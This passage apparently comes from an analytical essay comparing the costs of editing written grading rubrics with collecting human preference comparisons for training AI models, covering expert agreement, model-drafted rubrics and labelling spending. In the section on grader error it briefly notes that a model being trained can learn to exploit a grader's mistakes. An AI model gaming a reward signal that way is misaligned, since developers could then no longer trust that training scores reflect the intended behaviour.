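| Last three | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

For the last three versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. But about two-thirds of the change from earlier versions came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. The paper attributes this to scores bunching near the maximum. The later notes had a median score of about 95%, and at least a quarter got full marks, so the scores differed too little to rank the notes well.

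The paper attributes the rest to better rubrics from the model, but o3 appears to have written one rubric per case, and the team appears to have used the same 823 throughout. If so, the model's rubrics can't have improved, because only the notes changed. The clinicians' and the model's rubrics also had to overlap, because each rubric typically had only about five criteria, and one had to cover completeness and another repetition. Clinicians could also start from a pre-filled rubric, so they may not have written all their criteria from scratch.

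The price comparison is also flawed, because the team never put o3's rubrics through the test that almost half of the clinicians' drafts failed. The $0.02 is the price of an unchecked draft, compared with about $16 for each clinician's draft. Shah, the lead author, works for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe and paid for the clinicians' work. A model may still be able to write good rubrics, but the study is weak evidence that they can replace a clinician's.

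Training a model on both kinds of rubric is a better test. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, researchers at Scale AI trained a small Qwen model on rubrics written by people or by o3-mini. The human-written rubrics gave better results on seven of nine measures. On new questions, graded with human-written rubrics, the scores were:

| Rubrics used in training | General questions | Expert science and maths questions |
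|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 33.6 |
| Written by o3-mini | 58.8 | 37.1 |
| Written by people | 61.0 | 39.2 |
| Written by people, with o3-mini's additions | 63.2 | 41.5 |

The model-written rubrics produced about 60% of the improvement that the human-written ones did. The test somewhat favours the human rubrics, since people wrote the grading criteria to the same guidelines, and o3-mini is an old model. Combining the two worked best. During training, o3-mini compared pairs of responses and added criteria missing from the human rubric, which raised the win rate on one public benchmark by more than eight percentage points.

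*Rubricon* describes a more elaborate way to generate rubrics. A model writes five drafts, keeps the one that best separates strong responses from weak ones, looks for gaps, and removes criteria that reward the wrong thing. The researchers ranked eight models' responses to each task using these rubrics and expert-written ones. The two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.428, and 0.388 on HealthBench. The generated rubrics are far from interchangeable with the expert-written ones, though the paper doesn't report how well two experts' rubrics would agree on the same responses.

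Even so, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on these rubrics scored about 20% higher than before on new HealthBench prompts, graded on the physicians' own criteria. The researchers compared the rubrics with those from another automatic method, so the result doesn't show how much better physician-written rubrics would have been. Experts had also helped indirectly, because the generator saw a physician's example response to each HealthBench prompt and an expert's step-by-step reasoning for PRBench. The researchers recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics.

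In *OFFICETOWN*, Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 406 office tasks, had one language model draft the rubrics and another check them, and then asked 71 professionals to suggest edits, delete or merge criteria, and rate the importance of each one. Experts need to review human drafts as well. After a second expert had edited each PRBench rubric, an independent expert still disputed about 6% of the criteria.

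Having a model write the draft saves a developer more when there are many rubrics. If reviewing a rubric takes a quarter as long as writing one, which is only a guess, the clinicians' bill for 6,000 prompts falls from $335,000 to about $84,000. A model's draft saves little on a single rule like VERA-MH's, because most of the expert time goes into labelling conversations.

### When the experts disagree

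OpenAI's agreement figures allow an estimate of how reliable a clinician's label is. If each clinician gives the correct yes-or-no verdict with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent, two of them agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Agreement of 71 to 77% then implies that each clinician is right 82 to 87% of the time. A perfect grader would seem to have only that accuracy if the developer tested it against labels from one clinician per response. Taking the majority verdict of several clinicians helps, at a price. For the 800 labels in the plan proposed earlier for a new rule, at five minutes each:

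| Clinicians per response | Majority verdict correct | Hours | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82–87% | 67 | $6,700 |
| 3 | 92–95% | 200 | $20,000 |
| 5 | 96–98% | 333 | $33,300 |

The developer could save money by using one clinician for the tuning labels and three for the test. But the calculation assumes that there is a correct answer and that clinicians' errors are random.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and then rated 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities, using a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about hallucinations,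 suicide and self-harm.

The psychiatrists were closer in their ratings than these correlations suggest. Their ratings were typically about half a point from their shared average, and the correlation is low partly because many responses got similar ratings. Still, the disagreement was far from random. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 for clarity about the limits of AI, including 96% of those that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

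In interviews, the psychiatrists explained why their ratings differed. The stricter one gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Averaging their ratings gives a 3, a score neither of them agrees with, and hiring more psychiatrists would only show how many hold each view. Jafari and colleagues conclude that developers should use methods that preserve such disagreements instead of averaging the ratings.

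With a written rule, though, the developer can avoid much of this dispute by splitting the question. Both psychiatrists would presumably agree on whether a response contains the words "I'm an AI". They disagree about whether it has to, which is a policy decision. VERA-MH settles this in its rubric, which counts failing to remind the user as "suboptimal" but not harmful. This may be one reason its clinicians agreed so much more closely, although they also worked for the same company and got feedback along the way.

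Clinicians can disagree even when they use a detailed rubric. Bentley and colleagues took the majority verdict as the gold label, and a quarter of those labels came from a two-to-one vote. The most common disagreement was between the two extremes, with one clinician calling the chatbot's behaviour best practice and another calling it potentially harmful. When that happens, the developer should find out what the clinicians disagree about before counting votes. If they disagree about the rule, someone has to choose a standard and rewrite the item.

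Once professionals have defined a rule precisely, people who charge less may be able to apply it. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. Non-specialists then labelled the responses, and they agreed with one another well enough for the researchers to use their consensus as the reference. Their agreement doesn't prove that psychiatrists would have given the same labels. In a test in *Rubricon*, non-experts who applied criteria from finance, consulting and physics matched the experts' verdicts only 64% of the time. GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched 72.5% of the time, so a developer who checked that grader against the non-experts' labels would have been using a reference less accurate than the grader.

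## Does the labelling shrink, or move to fewer people?

Editing a criterion usually takes fewer hours of human work than collecting new comparisons, but it isn't always cheaper, because ordinary comparisons cost so little that the cost of running the grader can cancel the saving. An edit saves the most money when only professionals can judge the rule, and then a handful of people decide what the model learns.

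### One ledger for both routes

The full cost of each route is a sum:

$$C_{\text{edit}} = D + G + A + V + P + T$$

$$C_{\text{comparisons}} = I + H + Q + M + P + T$$

The costs of editing the rule are drafting the criterion ($D$), the gold labels ($G$), adjusting the grader ($A$), and the grader's verdicts during training ($V$). The costs of collecting new comparisons are writing the annotators' instructions ($I$), the human comparisons ($H$), auditing the annotators ($Q$), and training and running the reward model ($M$). Both totals also include prompts ($P$) and training and testing the model ($T$), which includes fresh labels to catch loopholes during training.

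$P$ and $T$ cancel. $D$ and $I$ nearly cancel, because somebody has to write the rule down precisely for a person or for a grader. Mu and colleagues describe $A$ and $Q$ as similar work too. They call both a form of "prompt" tuning, in which staff look for mistakes and reword the instructions. If $M$ is small enough to ignore, the edit is cheaper when $G + V < H$, or

$$n_h > \frac{n_g\,k\,p_g + rV}{p_h}$$

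If the developer collects new comparisons, it buys $n_h$ of them at a price of $p_h$ each. If it changes the reward rule instead, $k$ people label each of $n_g$ gold responses at a price of $p_g$ per verdict, and the developer pays the grading bill $V$ for each of $r$ training runs.

The price per comparison matters most among these numbers, as a deliberately close case shows. Suppose changing the rule requires two experts to label 400 gold responses each, at an assumed five minutes per response and $100 an hour. That takes 67 hours and costs about $6,700. Ten thousand comparisons cost the same at $0.67 each, the price that Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023. Grading one training run adds $2,600 to the cost of changing the rule, so the change costs more than the comparisons. But if the comparisons needed the same experts, at five minutes each, they would cost about $83,000.

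| Who makes the comparisons | Price of each | Break-even, labels only | Break-even with grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, at the lowest recent price | $0.10 | 66,700 | 92,700 |
| Crowdworkers, at the 2023 estimate | $0.67 | 9,950 | 13,800 |
| Crowdworkers, at Banerjee and colleagues' price | $1.30 | 5,100 | 7,100 |
| The same experts | $8.33 | 800 | 1,100 |

A developer who would have collected 3,000 comparisons should still collect them if crowdworkers can judge the rule, but should edit the criterion instead if only the experts can. Who can judge the rule affects this choice more than any plausible change in the number of gold labels.

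### Three edits

The cost estimates for the three edits below use the same assumptions wherever possible. The alternative is always 3,000 well-chosen comparisons, which cost $0.67 each unless they need a clinician. A new or changed criterion needs 500 gold responses, 100 for tuning the grader and 400 for testing it. Staff and clinicians cost $100 an hour, and all the times are guesses.

The first edit stops the model from apologising in hard refusals. The old gold labels still hold, so one staff member labels 50 borderline phrases, at twelve seconds each. An annotator takes a minute to compare two short refusals.

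For the second case, suppose a company's model has always refused questions about picking locks. The company now wants it to explain how lock-picking works but still refuse to help someone break into a particular building. Two policy staff judge all 500 gold responses, taking a minute for each. A comparison takes two minutes because the annotator has to read two answers and decide whether the new rule allows each one.

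The third case is a rule that the model must not affirm a user's delusions. One clinician labels each tuning response and three label each test response, with each label taking five minutes. Collecting new comparisons instead takes one clinician five minutes per comparison. One clinician is enough for comparisons because training a reward model on thousands of them averages out some random mistakes, whereas a mistake in a test label directly affects the measured accuracy.

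| | Style rule | Refusal boundary | Clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Edit:** judgements | 50 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Hours | 0.2 | 17 | 108 |
| Cost of labels | $20 | $1,700 | $10,800 |
| Cost of grading one run | $2,600 | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| People | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| **Comparisons:** judgements | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Hours | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| Cost | $2,000 | $2,000 | $25,000 |
| People | 20 | 20 | 20 |

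(Twenty annotators could finish in about a week, at the pace Liu and colleagues reported. Six is the number of clinicians who labelled conversations for VERA-MH, the suicide-risk rubric.)

Editing the rule takes about a 300th of the human hours needed to collect new comparisons for the style rule, a sixth for the boundary rule, and a little under half for the clinical rule. The largest proportional saving is for the style rule, where labour was already cheap. The edit costs more than the comparisons for the first two rules and about half as much for the third.

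The reason is the cost of grading, which can be much lower. Grading a run with GPT-6 Luna costs about $510, including reasoning, instead of $2,600. The style edit then costs $530, a quarter of the price of the comparisons, and the boundary edit costs $2,200, about the same as the comparisons. A company that already runs a grader on every rollout pays nothing extra to reverse or reword an existing criterion, as long as the change can wait for the next scheduled run.

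The clinical result is the least secure, because it depends on a verdict and a comparison taking the same amount of time. In JudgmentBench, lawyers chose between two pieces of work in less than half the time they needed to score one against a full rubric. If clinicians could choose between two responses in two minutes, the 3,000 comparisons would take 100 hours and cost $10,000, slightly less than the edit's labels alone. But for the edit, clinicians judge one criterion rather than a full rubric, so five minutes may be too long for a verdict as well.

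Five hundred gold responses is also a high estimate for one rule, since OpenAI's entire gold set had 518 responses across three response types. Mu and colleagues list their 132 hard refusals as 88 training examples and 44 test examples. Labelling 132 responses for the boundary edit would take 4.4 hours instead of 17, but with 44 test labels, a measured accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about ±9 points.

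### The second edit and the tenth

The case for written criteria depends mostly on rules changing more than once. If the company later wants the apology back, it can restore it without new labels. If it narrows the lock-picking rule again, it needs to recheck only the responses labelled as violations, which are half of a gold set split equally between violations and compliant responses. The same is true of the clinical rule.

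But after several rounds of training, the model no longer writes responses like the ones in the gold set, so a grader that does well on the old responses may do badly on the new ones. Suppose the developer replaces the whole set at the tenth edit.

| Human verdicts | First edit | Second edit | Tenth edit | All ten | Hours for all ten | Hours for ten rounds of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
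| Style rule | 50 | 0 | 500 | 550 | 2 | 500 |
| Refusal boundary | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clinical rule | 1,300 | 650 | 1,300 | 7,800 | 650 | 2,500 |

The last column assumes that the developer collects 3,000 new comparisons every time. This overstates the work, since annotators stay trained, prompts can be reused, and some old preferences remain valid after a rule changes. If half the comparisons could be reused, ten rounds for the refusal boundary would take 550 hours, still more than five times as long as the edits.

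Reward models also become what Lee and colleagues call "stale" within a single training run, because they learn from responses that the model being trained wrote at the start, and its responses then change. When a language model scored new summaries directly, people preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a reward model trained on the same language model's choices. Adjusting for length reduced that to 56%. The scorer gave one overall rating from 1 to 10 and used no rubric, so the result supports direct grading in general more than grading against criteria.

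If every edit gets its own training run, frequent editing saves less money than a comparison of hours would suggest. Grading for ten runs would cost $26,000, more than the $20,100 for 30,000 human comparisons at $0.67 each. A company that changes its rules often would spend less if it saved up its edits and trained on them together.

A company with years of human comparisons can also keep them and edit the rules to make corrections on top. When Mu and colleagues added their rules to a reward model trained on human safety data, the resulting medium-sized model answered about 16 percentage points more of the safe requests than a model trained on the human data alone.

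### A worse grader, or more criteria

A grader's random mistakes weaken a rule without reversing it. Suppose each flagged apology costs a response $w$ points, and the grader catches a share $d$ of apologies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other responses. On average, an apology lowers the reward by

$$w(d - f)$$

A grader that catches 80% of bad responses and wrongly flags 5% of good ones delivers three-quarters of the intended penalty, so the developer could compensate by raising $w$ by a third. With a grader that catches 30% and wrongly flags 20%, the developer would have to multiply $w$ by ten, and a fifth of the good responses would then receive the larger penalty. Raising $w$ doesn't help with mistakes that the model can learn to exploit.

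Measuring the accuracy of a worse grader costs only a little more. For a margin of ±3 points, the developer needs about 300 more test labels at 80% accuracy than at 90%, which costs about $1,000 if two staff each spend a minute per label. The large expense is training a grader when no available one can apply the rule. Meta's experts gave at least 84,000 verdicts for that purpose, by the estimate given earlier, which is 28 times the 3,000 judgements on the other route. A developer who would have to train a grader should buy comparisons instead.

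Reward models trained on human comparisons are imperfect too. Lee and colleagues trained such models and tested them on human choices they had held back. The models' picks matched the human choice in 79% of comparisons for summaries, 76% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. Some of the mismatches arise because people disagree with one another, and these percentages aren't directly comparable to a grader's accuracy on one criterion. Still, a developer who rejects a grader for being wrong 10% of the time may end up with a reward model that is wrong more often.

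Adding criteria makes an edit take longer but barely changes the time a person needs for a comparison, because people consider all of a response's qualities at once when they choose between two. If each criterion needs its own gold set, editing six boundary rules takes 100 hours, as long as the round of comparisons, and editing only three clinical rules takes longer than the comparisons.

Experts can avoid most of this extra work by answering several questions after a single reading. If each extra question adds one minute to the original five minutes, another clinical criterion takes 22 hours instead of 108. With up to seven criteria, editing the rule then still takes less time than collecting new comparisons. But the same 500 responses must contain enough violations of every rule. Similarly, 3,000 comparisons that are enough for one rule may not be enough for seven.

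When every prompt has its own rubric, checking 6,000 rubrics takes 200 hours, twice as long as collecting comparisons about the refusal boundary.

### The case that labour shrinks

People who think written rules reduce labour can argue that a company decides once what counts as a violation, and a machine then applies that decision to millions of responses. When the company collects human comparisons instead, annotators spend most of their time repeating a decision it has already made. For example, if the company has already decided that refusals shouldn't include an apology, it learns nothing new when the 2,000th annotator prefers the refusal without one.

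A reward model also applies a small amount of human judgement to many responses, which weakens the point about millions of responses. In a run with 96,000 rollouts, the 1,000 gold verdicts on the refusal boundary guide 96,000 grader verdicts, or 96 per human verdict. The 3,000 comparisons guide 96,000 scores, or 32 per comparison, so the edit covers three times as many responses per human judgement.

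Experiments by Lee and colleagues provide better evidence. They replaced all the human preferences with a language model's. Human evaluators judged 88% of the resulting model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for a model trained on human preferences. For summaries and helpful conversation, evaluators liked the two about equally. The labelling model had only written instructions and, in some versions, a few examples.

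But choosing those instructions still required human labels. For each task, the team tested different wordings on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples and used the one that made the labeller agree most often with human preferences. The examples came from existing datasets, so they cost the researchers nothing. A company with a new rule has no such dataset and would have to pay for a smaller one of its own, called the gold set.

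### The case that it moves

Critics of this accounting would say that the remaining hours are the important ones. Two policy staff now do the work of 20 annotators, or six clinicians do the work of 20, and any mistake they make affects every score.

Suppose 15% of qualified people read a rule in some unusual way. If one expert labels the gold set, the grader has a 15% chance of learning the unusual reading and applying it everywhere. A majority would share that reading 6% of the time with three experts, and less than once in 10,000 with 20 annotators, if the developer recruits them independently. Twenty annotators would still produce some contradictory labels, but the reward model would mostly learn the common reading.

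The wording of the labeller's instructions can also have a large effect. When Lee and colleagues gave their labeller more detailed instructions and asked it to reason first, its agreement with people rose only from 76.1% to 78.0%. Yet people preferred the summaries from the model trained on those labels 59% of the time (55% after adjusting for length). But the reward model trained on the better labels agreed with people less often than the other reward model, 74.2% against 77.9%, so a developer who chose between them by that test would have picked the one that led to worse summaries. This is only one experiment on one task, but it is a reason to have people judge the finished model, however well the grader did on the gold set.

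Mu and colleagues warn that their own method, by moving safety feedback from people to language models, "reduces the level of human supervision" and may magnify the models' biases. They recommend measuring those biases and suggest using human data alongside the rules. This concern differs a little from the one about experts, because a grader can have a bias that none of the people who wrote or checked the rule share, such as treating formal English as more respectful. Testing the grader against the gold set will reveal this bias only if someone thought to include informal responses.

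The critics overstate how much authority moves from 20 people to two when a developer drops the annotators. A small group already set the standard under the old system, because researchers wrote the annotators' instructions and annotators were supposed to follow the policy even if they disagreed with it.

The developer does lose 20 new readers of the rule. Some of them would have misunderstood it, like the annotators who favoured responses with a US suicide hotline number. But annotators' mistakes and questions are also how staff find out that an instruction is unclear. A grader applies some reading of "diverse" to every response without asking what the word means, and staff learn which reading only if they check.

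Adding outside opinions back into the edit takes fairly little work for the lock-picking rule. Twenty outsiders could each judge the same 50 borderline responses, at a minute per response, in 17 hours altogether. That would double the human work of the edit to 34 hours, a third of the time needed for new comparisons, and give staff 20 opinions on each of the hardest cases. For the clinical rule, 20 clinicians spending five minutes per response would take 83 hours and bring the edit to 192 hours, not far below the 250 needed for comparisons. Editing a rule like that mostly moves the labour to fewer people, and a developer who wants a broad range of professional opinion will need nearly as many hours as new comparisons would take.

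### Industry spending on human data

Written criteria may save labour, but AI companies still spend more on human data every year. Zhu and Kang estimate that labelling in 2024 cost 3.1 times as much as the computing for the year's leading models. They added up the revenue of labelling companies such as Scale AI, which took in about $870 million that year, and compared it with the reported training costs of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. By their figures, spending on labelling grew 88-fold in a year while spending on computing grew 1.3-fold, although they attribute much of the increase in labelling to one fast-growing company, Mercor.

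Will DePue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that current spending across all vendors is roughly $7 billion a year, not counting the AI companies' internal work. He expects more than $100 billion a year by 2030.

In calculating the ratio of 3.1, Zhu and Kang counted only the computing for each model's final training run and left out the experiments that led up to it. Epoch AI found that final runs were a small share of research computing at all three companies it studied, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If final runs were a tenth of the total, labelling would cost about 0.3 times as much as computing.

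Human data looks like a modest expense within the wider budget. Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That six-month total exceeds DePue's estimate for all data vendors over a full year, though it presumably includes the cost of running Claude for customers. Companies also pay researchers to design better ways of producing data, and vendors' revenue doesn't include those salaries.

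Zhu and Kang's two case studies depend just as heavily on an assumed price, $100 per data point. At that price, the human data would have cost 167 times as much as the computing for SkyRL-SQL, and 28 times as much for MiniMax-M1. At $0.67, the ratios would be 1.1 and 0.2. Writing a training problem with a checkable answer surely costs more than collecting a preference, so $0.67 is too low for these models. $100 would likewise be the wrong price for a comparison or a verdict on an apology.

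The type of work being bought has also changed. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes firms that hire lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. One of them, Handshake, had nearly doubled its annualised revenue from this work since January, to almost $1 billion. DePue also sees demand shifting from unskilled labelling to specialist work. This fits the argument that judgement is moving to experts, but much of the work teaches models to do professional tasks and is unrelated to changing a rule. According to SemiAnalysis, AI companies also outsource the building of practice environments for their agents, including copies of existing websites. The same totals include this software engineering work.

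Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, but pays only roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

Even a precise total for rule changes alone wouldn't show what each change costs, because companies may make more changes when each one costs less. For the clinical rule, a round of comparisons costs $25,000 and the labels for a first edit cost $10,800. If a company used to change one such rule a year using comparisons and now writes ten new ones a year, its labelling cost per rule has fallen by more than half, but its annual bill for clinicians has risen from $25,000 to $108,000.
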